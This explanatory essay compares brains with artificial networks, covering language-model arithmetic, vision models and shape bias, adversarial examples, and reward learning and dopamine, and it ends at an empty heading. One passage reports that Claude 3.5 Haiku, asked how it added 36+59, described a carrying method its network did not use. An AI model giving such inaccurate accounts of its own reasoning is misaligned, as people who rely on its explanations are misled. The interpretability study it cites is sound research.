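# Biological cognition and AI systems: what the likeness guides, where it ends, and what that means for trust

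## Neurons, artificial networks and the meaning of trust

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small, similar calculations. Its settings come from training on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. The name and part of the design come from the nervous system. These networks recognise images, steer robots and write text. The best known are language models, which engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers compare such systems with brains, sometimes to build better systems and sometimes to understand existing ones. The comparison also matters for trust, because people have a lifetime's practice in judging when to depend on another person, and it is unclear how much of that practice applies to a machine that gives the same answers.

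A person asked which month comes six months after August will answer February, and so will Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. Goodfire's plain-language account of the model's method, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, suggests that a person might run through the months one by one or picture them in a circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. They showed this by copying part of the network's internal activity from one question into another. Activity copied from the August question into an ordinary addition problem tended to make the model output 14, and activity copied from 6+8 into a question about months tended to make it output February. The same 28 artificial units do the adding for plain numbers, months, weekdays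 and hours.

Most people who get the August question right could also work out which month comes thirty months after August, perhaps slowly. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the model on 1,074 questions of this form. It correctly answered all 66 questions in which the month's number plus the offset came to 12 or less, but only about one in three of the rest, whose sums run up to 96. Its overall accuracy was 36.3%. The model often adds correctly even when its final answer is wrong. Feucht and colleagues found the correct sum inside the network in 63% of their interventions on wrongly answered questions, so much of the trouble lies in converting the sum back to a month.

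Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few correct answers can show that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if anyone who answers all of them correctly, and whose interpretation of the concept is one that humans actually hold, must understand the concept correctly. An exam built on keystones is a valid test of a language model only if the model's possible misunderstandings match the human ones.

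To test whether models' errors match people's, Mancoridis and colleagues gave seven models from 2024 and early 2025 tasks on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Where the definition was correct, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When judging whether an example fitted the concept, they scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing. Newer models have since replaced these seven, but the argument about exams depends on whether a system's errors resemble human ones, not on these particular rates, and that has to be established again for each new system.

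### The neuron and the artificial unit

A neuron is a cell that maintains a small voltage across its membrane. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down. When it passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which travels along the cell's output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the junctions with other cells, where the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with experience. Other chemicals, such as dopamine and acetylcholine, act more diffusely, altering how readily whole groups of neurons respond and how easily their synapses change. Neuroscientists call this modulation, and it means the same wiring can behave differently when an animal is sleepy than when it is alert.

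The artificial unit keeps little of this. It is a single number, y, computed from other numbers:

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Each xᵢ is an input, each wᵢ is the weight on that input, Σ means "add up the products", b is a constant called the bias, and f is a simple function. A common choice for f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take inputs of 2, 1 and 3, weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and a bias of −0.25. The products are 1, −1 and 0.75, which add up to 0.75. Adding the bias gives 0.5, so y = 0.5. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the total falls to −0.5 and y becomes 0. The negative weight acts roughly like a synapse that makes the next cell less likely to fire, and y is something like a firing rate, which leaves out the individual spikes and their timing.

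Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the ancestor of this unit in 1943. Their unit either fired or did not, and they showed that networks of such units can carry out logical operations. For example, a unit that fires only when both of its inputs are on computes "and". Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, added learning. It sorted inputs into two classes and adjusted its weights after a mistake.

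Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that one layer of such units cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Two layers can do this if, using the same f, one unit computes f(x₁ + x₂), another computes f(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and a third subtracts twice the second result from the first. With one input on, the first two units give 1 and 0, and the third gives 1. With both on, they give 2 and 1, and the third gives 0. The first two units re-describe the input in a form that makes the final step easy, and their pattern of activity is a simple case of what researchers call a representation.

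### From layers to a language model

Large networks have many layers and far too many weights for anyone to choose by hand, so training sets them. The program runs an example through the layers, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. Backpropagation, an algorithm that passes error signals backwards through the layers, calculates the direction and size of each shift. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, and only the activity passing through them changes with each input.

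A model can learn something narrower than the rule behind its training examples. Todd and colleagues gave the Llama model extra training on month questions with sums up to 24. Accuracy over the full range rose from 36.3% to 71.9%, but the gains were mainly for sums up to 36, twelve beyond the trained range. A person who understood that whole years can be subtracted would have no reason to apply the rule only up to 36.

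A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components that work on these lists. Layers of artificial units process the numbers at each token's position, and attention layers carry information from one position to another. An attention layer contains several attention heads. Each head calculates how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and adds information from those tokens in proportion to their relevance. In the August question, Feucht and colleagues found that the offset, "six", reaches the position of the last token at about layer 15, and that units in layer 18 combine it with the month. After the final layer, the program uses the numbers at that last position to calculate a probability for every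 token in the vocabulary. It picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

### Marr's three levels

Llama and the person both reach February, but by different procedures. David Marr, a neuroscientist who moved to an artificial intelligence laboratory to study vision, supplied the standard vocabulary for such cases. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) explains it by asking three questions about a supermarket cash register. The first is what problem the register solves and why that is the right problem. It adds, and addition is right because it fits what we expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and a refund cancels a purchase. The second question is what procedure it uses, meaning a way of writing numbers and a set of steps, such as adding the rightmost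 digits first and carrying. The third is what physical machinery it runs on, in this case wires and transistors. A child who adds on paper and carries digits may follow exactly the same procedure on entirely different machinery.

A language model can solve the same problem as the child by a different procedure. Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36+59. One path in the network works out that the answer is near 92, while a parallel path works out that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That account would have been true of Marr's child, but it did not describe what the network had done. The finding is a case study, and the tracing method relies on a simplified stand-in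 for the real network. The researchers check its results by intervening in the original network, and they say the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Differences in procedure matter most when a system is pushed to its limits or lacks information it needs, because, as Marr observed, different procedures then fail in very different ways. He also pointed out that every way of writing numbers makes some facts obvious and others hard to see. Base ten, for example, makes it easy to spot powers of ten, while binary makes it easy to spot powers of two. Llama's method fits both observations. According to Goodfire, the model represents a number as positions on several circles, one for each of several remainders. The number 17 is at 1 on the circle for twos, 2 on the circle for fives and 7 on the circle for tens, and larger circles distinguish it from 7 or 27.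 This suits ordinary sums but gives no special help with counting in twelves, which calendar months require.

Marr gave priority to the problem being solved. He wrote that trying to understand perception from neurons alone is like trying to understand bird flight from feathers without aerodynamics. He also dismissed the objection that brains work in parallel and computers in series, because that difference in procedure does not settle whether a computer can do the same task. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) defends keeping all three levels because each contributes something the others do not. This seems the safer position for anyone deciding whether to depend on a system, since a description of the problem gives the right answer but does not show where a particular system will fail to reach it.

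### What it means for biology to guide AI

"Brain-inspired" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. It can mean that biology was a source of ideas. In *Bridging Minds and Machines*, a review of the links between AI and cognitive science, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) count attention mechanisms and some forms of artificial memory among the techniques with roots in theories of cognition. The origin of a technique reveals little about the finished system. The review also notes that networks store knowledge in their weights and lack the selective forgetting and spontaneous rehearsal of biological memory.

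Engineers may also treat biology as a constraint on design, using only what a nervous system could use, such as spikes or learning rules that need only the information available at the synapse, even where another method would perform better. Marr gives a reason for caution, which is that a procedure that suits a brain may suit a computer badly, and vice versa. Connections in a brain outnumber its nerve cells by about ten thousand to one, because they grow individually and in three dimensions, whereas connections in the computers of his day were costly and roughly as numerous as the switching elements. His contrast is dated, since modern chips do a great deal in parallel, but some procedures still suit a given kind of hardware better than others.

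Finally, biology may serve as a yardstick for interpreting a system, wherever its design came from. Marr and Tomaso Poggio wrote two programs for judging depth from a pair of images. Experiments on human vision ruled out the first as an account of what the brain does and supported the second, although both addressed the same problem. The experiments tested how closely the programs resembled human vision, which is separate from how well they worked. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) go further in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, treating human intelligence as one of many possible forms, and an uneven one, strong at seeing and moving but weak at calculation and probability. On that view, a system can be unlike us and do a task better than we do.

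### Trust, reliance and the grounds for them

Korteling and colleagues ask for which tasks and under what conditions it is safe to leave decisions to AI, and they argue that people who work with such systems need an accurate picture of how these differ from human minds. Answering their question requires distinguishing reliance from trust, which everyday speech mixes. People rely on a system when they act on its output. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on someone or something when failure would harm you. A clerk whose employer insists on a program may rely on it all day without trusting it, and a traveller may trust a translation app but never open it. Reliance is calibrated when people rely on a system where it is right and hold back where it is wrong, so more trust is not an improvement in itself.

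A driver can predict and explain the advice of her satellite navigation device without being justified in following it. She can predict that it will send her over the old bridge because it always does at this hour, and she can explain the advice if she knows that the device compares travel times and that its map marks the bridge as open. But if she saw the barriers go up yesterday, she isn't justified in following it. A driver who knows nothing about route calculation can still have a decent reason to follow the device tomorrow if she has followed it around this town two hundred times and arrived on time. The reason must be stronger when more is at stake, such as when a delay would mean missing an operation rather than arriving late at a friend's house.

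The same distinctions apply to the small Llama model. Its measured record is perfect for dates within the same calendar year, at least when questions are worded as the researchers worded them, and a user can rely on that record even though the model's procedure is odd. For dates past December, the record is a reason for distrust, because the model makes most of its mistakes there. Its correct answer of February for August plus six months falls in this unreliable range.

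## What machine vision took from the visual cortex, and where it differs

Biology's influence on AI is easiest to trace in vision. Recordings from the brains of cats suggested a design that engineers still use for image recognition. Networks with this design detect small patterns at many places in an image, then combine the results so that exact position matters less. These networks still make mistakes that people do not. Researchers have tried to bring them closer to human vision by changing their training, the input they receive and which objects they treat as similar.

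### From the cat's cortex to the convolutional network

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, reported recordings from 303 single cells in 40 anaesthetised cats. The cells were in the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes. They projected patterns of light onto a screen in front of each cat to map each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina where light can change the cell's firing. They classed 233 cells as simple. In one common type of simple cell, light on a narrow strip raises the firing rate and light on either side lowers it, so the best stationary stimulus is a slit of light that just fills the strip. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response sharply. Light covering the whole receptive field produced almost no response, because the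 two effects cancelled.

The other 70 cells were complex. They also needed a slit, edge or bar at a particular angle, but its exact position mattered less. One such cell responded to a horizontal slit anywhere within a region three degrees across, firing when the light came on in the lower half and when it went off in the upper half. Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme for both types. In their scheme, a simple cell receives input from several cells at the previous stage whose receptive fields lie along a line. A complex cell receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions, and any of them can make it fire. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* later turned this scheme into a program.

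Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built a computer model with a similar structure. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network that alternates layers of S-cells, which detect patterns as simple cells do, with layers of C-cells, which combine the outputs of neighbouring S-cells as complex cells do. Repeating the pair lets later layers respond to larger and more elaborate patterns. The network learned without labels, through repeated exposure to a set of patterns. Fukushima found that each pattern then activated a single C-cell in the last layer, wherever the pattern appeared and despite small changes in its size or shape.

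In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train a network with a related layout on labelled images of handwritten digits from American postal codes. Such networks became known as convolutional networks. Convolution means applying the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. For example, an image might be three rows high and six columns wide, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark, and the filter's three rows might all read −1, 2, −1. If only column 3 is bright, the filter centred on that column gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Centred one column to either side, it gives −3, which becomes 0 after applying the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each group of neighbouring outputs, which in this example are grouped in pairs.

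| Bright column | Filter outputs at columns 2, 3, 4 and 5 | After pooling in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Moving the bright line from column 2 to column 3 leaves the pooled result unchanged, but moving it to column 4 changes it. One pooling step therefore tolerates only small shifts, and networks need several to tolerate large ones. Like a simple cell, the filter also does not respond to an evenly bright image (−3 + 6 − 3 = 0) or to a horizontal line (−1 + 2 − 1 = 0).

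A convolutional network reuses the same weights, such as the nine in a three-by-three filter, across the whole image. A brain has no obvious way to do this, since each synapse joins its own pair of cells and a change at one does not automatically spread to its counterparts elsewhere in the visual field. Many newer systems, called vision transformers, have also moved away from the convolutional design. They cut an image into patches and process them with attention layers, much as a language model processes tokens.

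### Shape, texture and the cue-conflict test

A network might recognise an elephant by its outline or by its skin, and ordinary photographs cannot show which, because they contain both. Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two in 2019 in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a program that redraws one picture with the surface texture of another, producing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", whereas the networks leaned towards "elephant". The score from this cue-conflict test is the shape bias:

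shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network names the shape's category for 340 images, the texture's category for 660 and something else for 200. Its shape bias is 340 / 1,000, or 0.34. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports that adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90, while networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4. The formula ignores the 200 other answers, so a network could score highly by naming the shape in a few images and giving unrelated answers for the rest, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out.

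### Infant vision as a training schedule

Lu and colleagues suspected that the difference comes partly from early visual experience. A newborn's vision is blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and it improves over years, whereas a network usually trains on sharp colour images from the start. There is some evidence that this slow start matters in people. Children born with cataracts that are later removed can still have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of an image fit together, probably because they missed part of this normal development.

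To imitate this development in networks, Lu and colleagues gathered measurements of human vision from birth to age 25, fitted smooth curves to them and used the curves to alter the training images. The simulated age rises as training proceeds. For acuity, the program blurs each image. A newborn's vision is roughly 20/600, meaning that a newborn must be 20 feet away to see what an adult with normal vision can see at 600 feet. For an image 100 pixels wide, the program simulates this with a blur width of 4 pixels. The width shrinks in proportion as acuity improves, so at 20/60 it is 0.4 pixels. For colour, the program mixes a grey copy of the image with the original, moving from all grey at birth to full colour in adulthood.

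Contrast requires more calculation. Mathematically, an image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine stripes, each with its own strength. The program deletes the weak waves and rebuilds the image from the rest. The threshold for deletion at an age of t months is:

T = P·β·(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest wave in the image, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set how severe the filtering is at birth and how quickly it eases. With β at 0.0001 and C near 0, the program deletes waves with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. When C reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the program keeps every wave.

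The main experiment trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 1.5 million images in 565 categories and tested it only on sharp images. Training on sharp images alone gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. A variant tuned for shape, whose simulated age rose by one month with each pass through the training images, reached a shape bias of 0.90. In another variant, tuned for accuracy, the simulated age rose by four months per pass and so reached 25 years after 75 of the 300 passes. This variant had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.03%, slightly higher than with conventional training. A compromise between these settings reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. Shape bias could therefore increase substantially without reducing accuracy, but accuracy fell when shape bias came close to the human figure.

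The order in which a network sees degraded images contributes to its shape bias, so any benefit from these images is not due only to added variety. Lu and colleagues trained one network on images whose blur, contrast and colour changed in chronological order, and another on the same levels in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in chronological order kept a markedly higher shape bias.

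Lu and colleagues also trained networks on every combination of the three changes. In this experiment, all three together raised the shape bias from 0.34 to 0.85, and contrast development alone raised it to 0.73, about three quarters of that gain. Acuity development alone raised it only to 0.41, although most earlier studies had concentrated on blur. Their explanation is that strong, broad waves carry an object's overall form, while weak waves carry little except texture even when they are broad. Blurring keeps both kinds of broad wave, whereas the contrast filter removes the weak ones. Each combination had only one training run, so small differences between them may be chance, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is probably too large for that.

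A harder test hides the outline of an object, such as a teapot or a guitar, in the arrangement of a natural scene. A conventional ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.71% of images, and the shape-tuned variant did so in 36.21%. A high shape bias on the cue-conflict test did not guarantee success on this one. A network trained on pictures with swapped textures had one of the higher shape biases but identified only 14.32% of the hidden shapes. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from 2024, identified 15.17%, though the comparison is not entirely fair. The paper's main text describes such models as prompted to look for the shape, but the prompt given in its methods section was only to choose one of 1,000 category labels, and the name of the scene would be a reasonable answer.

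Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to video in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. They simulate infant vision by shifting from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, while preserving the continuity of moving scenes. Lu and colleagues caution that their own method is an abstraction and does not reproduce what an infant sees.

### Blurring without retraining

Wolff and colleagues found that models can show much of the human-like behaviour without special training. Other researchers had used Imagen, a Google model that generates pictures from text, to classify images. They found that it had a shape bias of 0.99 and suggested that learning to generate images might be the reason. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen first shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels. This removes fine detail and keeps broad patterns, as blurring does, and engineers call any such operation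 a low-pass filter.

They tested this explanation on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision transformer that learned to match images with captions. They blurred the test images without changing the network. Its shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96, matching the human figure. Its accuracy on a benchmark of distorted and unusual images fell from 0.78 to 0.72, the human average.

The benchmark also measures error consistency, which is how far two observers make mistakes on the same images after allowing for chance:

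κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80% of images correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, their error consistency (κ) is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. Blurring raised OpenCLIP's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37. People compared with one another average 0.43.

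The short exposure in the human experiment explains this. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly for the eye and the early visual system to pass on much fine detail, while the network received all of it. The blur that produced the best match to human errors is also close to the measured loss of detail in human vision at that exposure. When Wolff and colleagues used the human sensitivity curve itself as the filter, they got nearly the same error consistency, 0.365.

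The developmental and filtering accounts make different predictions. If early experience changes what a network learns, the network should still prefer shape when it receives sharp images. Lu and colleagues tested on sharp images, and their results support this. If likeness depends on the information that reaches the network, an ordinary network should behave more like a person when its input passes through a human-like filter and should return to texture when the filter is removed. The best amount of blur should also depend on viewing time, because people pick up finer detail when they look for longer. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer exposures, because people given more time move their eyes and make too few mistakes for a useful comparison.

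Both accounts can be partly right. Filtering at test time cannot explain why Lu and colleagues' networks preferred shape in sharp images, or why the order of training mattered. But Wolff and colleagues' result shows that a human-like score is poor evidence of a human-like training history. It may also help explain why blur had a much larger effect at test time than in training, although the studies used different networks. A network that receives sharp images later in training can still learn to use texture, but a blurred test image contains little texture.

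In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to generate images matters. They kept the network's design and data fixed and varied only the balance between training it to label images correctly and training it to model what images are like. At an intermediate balance, the network's shape bias came closest to the human figure, and it scored best on five other comparisons with people. Wolff and colleagues had shown that generative training is unnecessary for a high shape bias, but this result suggests that some of it can still help.

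A network cannot keep becoming both more accurate and more like a person in its errors. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on their benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67, and that the limit falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, because a classifier that makes no errors has none in common with people. Some of the more accurate vision models also match recorded brain activity less well, and tests that predict neurons from artificial units can miss mismatches that appear when the units are predicted from the neurons. Someone who wants a system to find tumours will usually prefer a correct answer to a human-like one, but human-like errors matter more when a person has to anticipate what the system will miss.

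### Adversarial examples

Some of the least human-like errors come from deliberate changes to an image. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple recipe for such adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015):

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

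Here x is the original image as a list of numbers, and x′ is the altered one. L is the loss, which measures the network's error against the correct label, and ∇L is how L changes as each number in the image rises. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the alteration. The formula moves every number by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error.

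The changes add up because they all push the total in the same direction. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. Changing one input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the unit's total. Doing this for all 1,000 inputs adds 1.0, which would raise a total of −0.4 to 0.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the total by only about 0.03. This is why a network can cope with visible random noise and still fail on a change that nobody can see. A real network is more complicated, but its layers often respond to small changes in a similar way, and an image can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers.

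Lu and colleagues' developmental training made networks less vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Under the strongest version of Goodfellow's attack that they tried, accuracy was 40%, compared with 17% for conventional training. Under a stronger method that repeats the step several times, it was 39%, compared with 11%. However, the largest ε was only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as other settings in the paper suggest, that is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. A network that fails on most images after such a slight change is still far from human vision. Including adversarial examples in training, the usual defence, protected better against related attacks. But it took 4.62 times as much computing time, and the resulting networks were only about half as accurate as the developmentally trained one when random pixels were turned black or white.

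Adversarial changes to images can also influence people slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of the same picture. One was altered to make networks answer "cat", and the other to make them choose a different category. Asked which copy looked more like a cat, people chose the first more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The effect was a slight bias in a forced choice, and people did not mistake a vase for a cat, as a network might. The finding suggests that some of the patterns adversarial attacks exploit are real features of images to which people are weakly sensitive, and that networks give them far too much weight.

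### Vision-language models and the slant of a surface

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text and answer in words, can also fail in unfamiliar ways without an attacker. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, gave them images of folded surfaces covered in dots, where only the changing size and shape of the dots reveals how steeply each surface slants. People underestimate the slant, judging it at about 56% of its true value on regular dot patterns, but their estimates increase with the real slant. Models from six open families kept giving the same few answers, mostly 0 and plus or minus 45 degrees, largely regardless of the image. They also did no better than guessing when asked whether the fold pointed towards or away from the viewer, which people judge correctly about 86% of the time.

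The errors seem to arise mostly in turning visual information into words. A simple formula could recover the slant from activity in the vision part of Qwen2.5-VL, one of the models tested, so the information was present in the network but not reflected in its answers. Extra training on this task cut the average error of a small version of that model from 48.3 degrees to 4.7 and raised its accuracy on the direction of the fold to 96.8%, above the human rate, though its answers still clustered around certain values. Without such training, a model's fluent description of a room is a poor guide to whether it can judge the slope of a ramp there.

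### Teaching networks which things belong together

A network can also group objects differently from people, even when it recognises them correctly. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025) studied this with the odd-one-out task, in which a person or a network picks which of three images fits least well with the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of the background colour and texture.

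The remedy, called AligNet, draws on human judgements rather than the visual cortex. Cognitive scientists had collected millions of human choices of the odd one out among three images, but these covered only a few thousand images. Training a large network directly on so few made it fit those images too closely and perform worse on other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore kept an existing vision model fixed and trained a small adapter to imitate the human choices. This teacher model agreed with people 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because people disagree among themselves, the practical ceiling is 66.67%. The teacher then judged millions of new triplets drawn from about a million images, and the researchers used both its choices and its degrees of confidence to retrain other networks, called students.

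To check that the students had learned more than the teacher's quirks, the researchers collected new human judgements at several levels of detail. The models changed most on broad distinctions, such as those between animals and furniture. Before retraining, they agreed with the majority human choice between 36.09% of the time, barely above guessing, and 57.38%. Afterwards, agreement rose to between 65.70% and 68.56%. The models could exceed the 61.92% agreement among individual people because they were compared with the majority choice, which varies less than any one person's. Before retraining, one network placed images of lizards close to images of plants and fruit with similar colours or textures. Afterwards, it placed them close to other animals.

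Retraining also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. On broad distinctions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.184 to about 0.5. This could help users, because the retrained models tend to be less certain about cases that people find hard.

The retrained networks also did better on tasks that did not involve matching human opinion. They improved on tests in which the examples of a category differ from those in training, such as new breeds or subtypes. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. When the networks had to learn each new category from a single labelled image, performance improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It did not improve in the other eight, which is a reason to test a retrained model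 on the task at hand before replacing the original.

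## How animals and artificial networks learn and remember

Researchers in biology and computing have borrowed ideas about learning from each other. Experiments on how animals learn to expect food led to an algorithm for learning from reward, which neuroscientists later used to interpret brain recordings. Backpropagation, which trains almost every large network, has less basis in biology, and researchers are still looking for a version that a brain could run. The largest practical difference is that most artificial networks stop learning after training, while animals keep learning.

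### From conditioned rats to an algorithm

If a light always comes before food, a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. An experimenter can then add a sound to the light and keep delivering the food. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) explain in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that the rat still treats the light as a sign of food but learns nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. It is a problem for the idea that two things become linked just because they occur together, since the sound and the food repeatedly occurred together.

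Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that accounts for blocking:

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

V is how strongly a cue predicts reward, ΔV is the change in V after one trial, λ is the size of the reward, and ΣV is the combined prediction from all the cues present. The learning rate, α, sets how much of the error, λ − ΣV, goes into ΔV. If the light already predicts a reward of 1, adding the sound gives an error of 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the sound's prediction stays at zero. Under this rule, animals learn only when the outcome differs from what they expected.

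Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it ignores the delay between cue and reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto dealt with delays in the early 1980s through temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Schultz and colleagues trace back to data on animal behaviour. It calculates an error at every moment:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, r is the reward received between them, and V is the predicted total of future reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error, and the program adds αδ to V(s). *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) describes the method as comparing one prediction with the next, so that the program doesn't have to work out the whole future. A commuter does something similar when she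 expects a half-hour drive, meets a queue after ten minutes and now expects another half hour. She can correct her original estimate before she arrives.

In one example, a tone is followed one step later by a drop of juice worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and γ is 1. The tone sounds at unpredictable times, so the prediction just before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Prediction at the tone | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the juice is due | New prediction at the tone |
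|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The error at the juice shrinks from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 while the error at the tone grows. When the juice fails to arrive on the fourth trial, the error is negative and the prediction falls. If a flash of light then came before every tone, the positive error at the tone would train a prediction at the flash, even though no juice arrives at that point. Predictions can spread backwards along a chain of events in this way.

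### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

Schultz and colleagues showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow much the same pattern. A monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the recorded dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired the burst after the light and no longer after the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. An unpleasant puff of air to the hand did not produce the burst.

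A temporal-difference model reproduced these changes, but only with the added assumption that a light sets off a series of internal signals, one for each moment after it appears, and that each signal has its own weight. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain might represent a cue in this way. Critics of the theory have focused on this assumption.

Computer scientists, meanwhile, had improved the algorithm. The standard version learns the average reward, so it predicts 5 for a cue that leads to 0 or 10 with equal chance. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps many predictions at once and weights positive and negative errors differently for each. If positive errors count three times as much as negative ones, the prediction settles at 7.5, where three times the upward gap of 2.5 equals the downward gap of 7.5. If negative errors count three times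 as much, it settles at 2.5. Together, the predictions describe the whole range of likely rewards. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports that this can at least double the performance of some artificial systems.

Dabney and colleagues looked for the same spread in recordings from mice that received between 0.1 and 20 microlitres of liquid at random. The dopamine neurons switched from decreased to increased firing at different reward sizes, whereas they would all have switched at about the same size if they carried the same error. In response to the same 5-microlitre reward, 13 of 40 cells fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. The differences were consistent across two halves of the data, and cells that responded more steeply to positive errors tended to switch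 at larger rewards, as the theory requires. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson take the result as a sign that AI research is on the right track, because the brain already uses the algorithm. That interpretation is generous, because distributional learning had already worked well on video games and its resemblance to mouse neurons adds little to the case for using it in a machine.

### A rival account of dopamine

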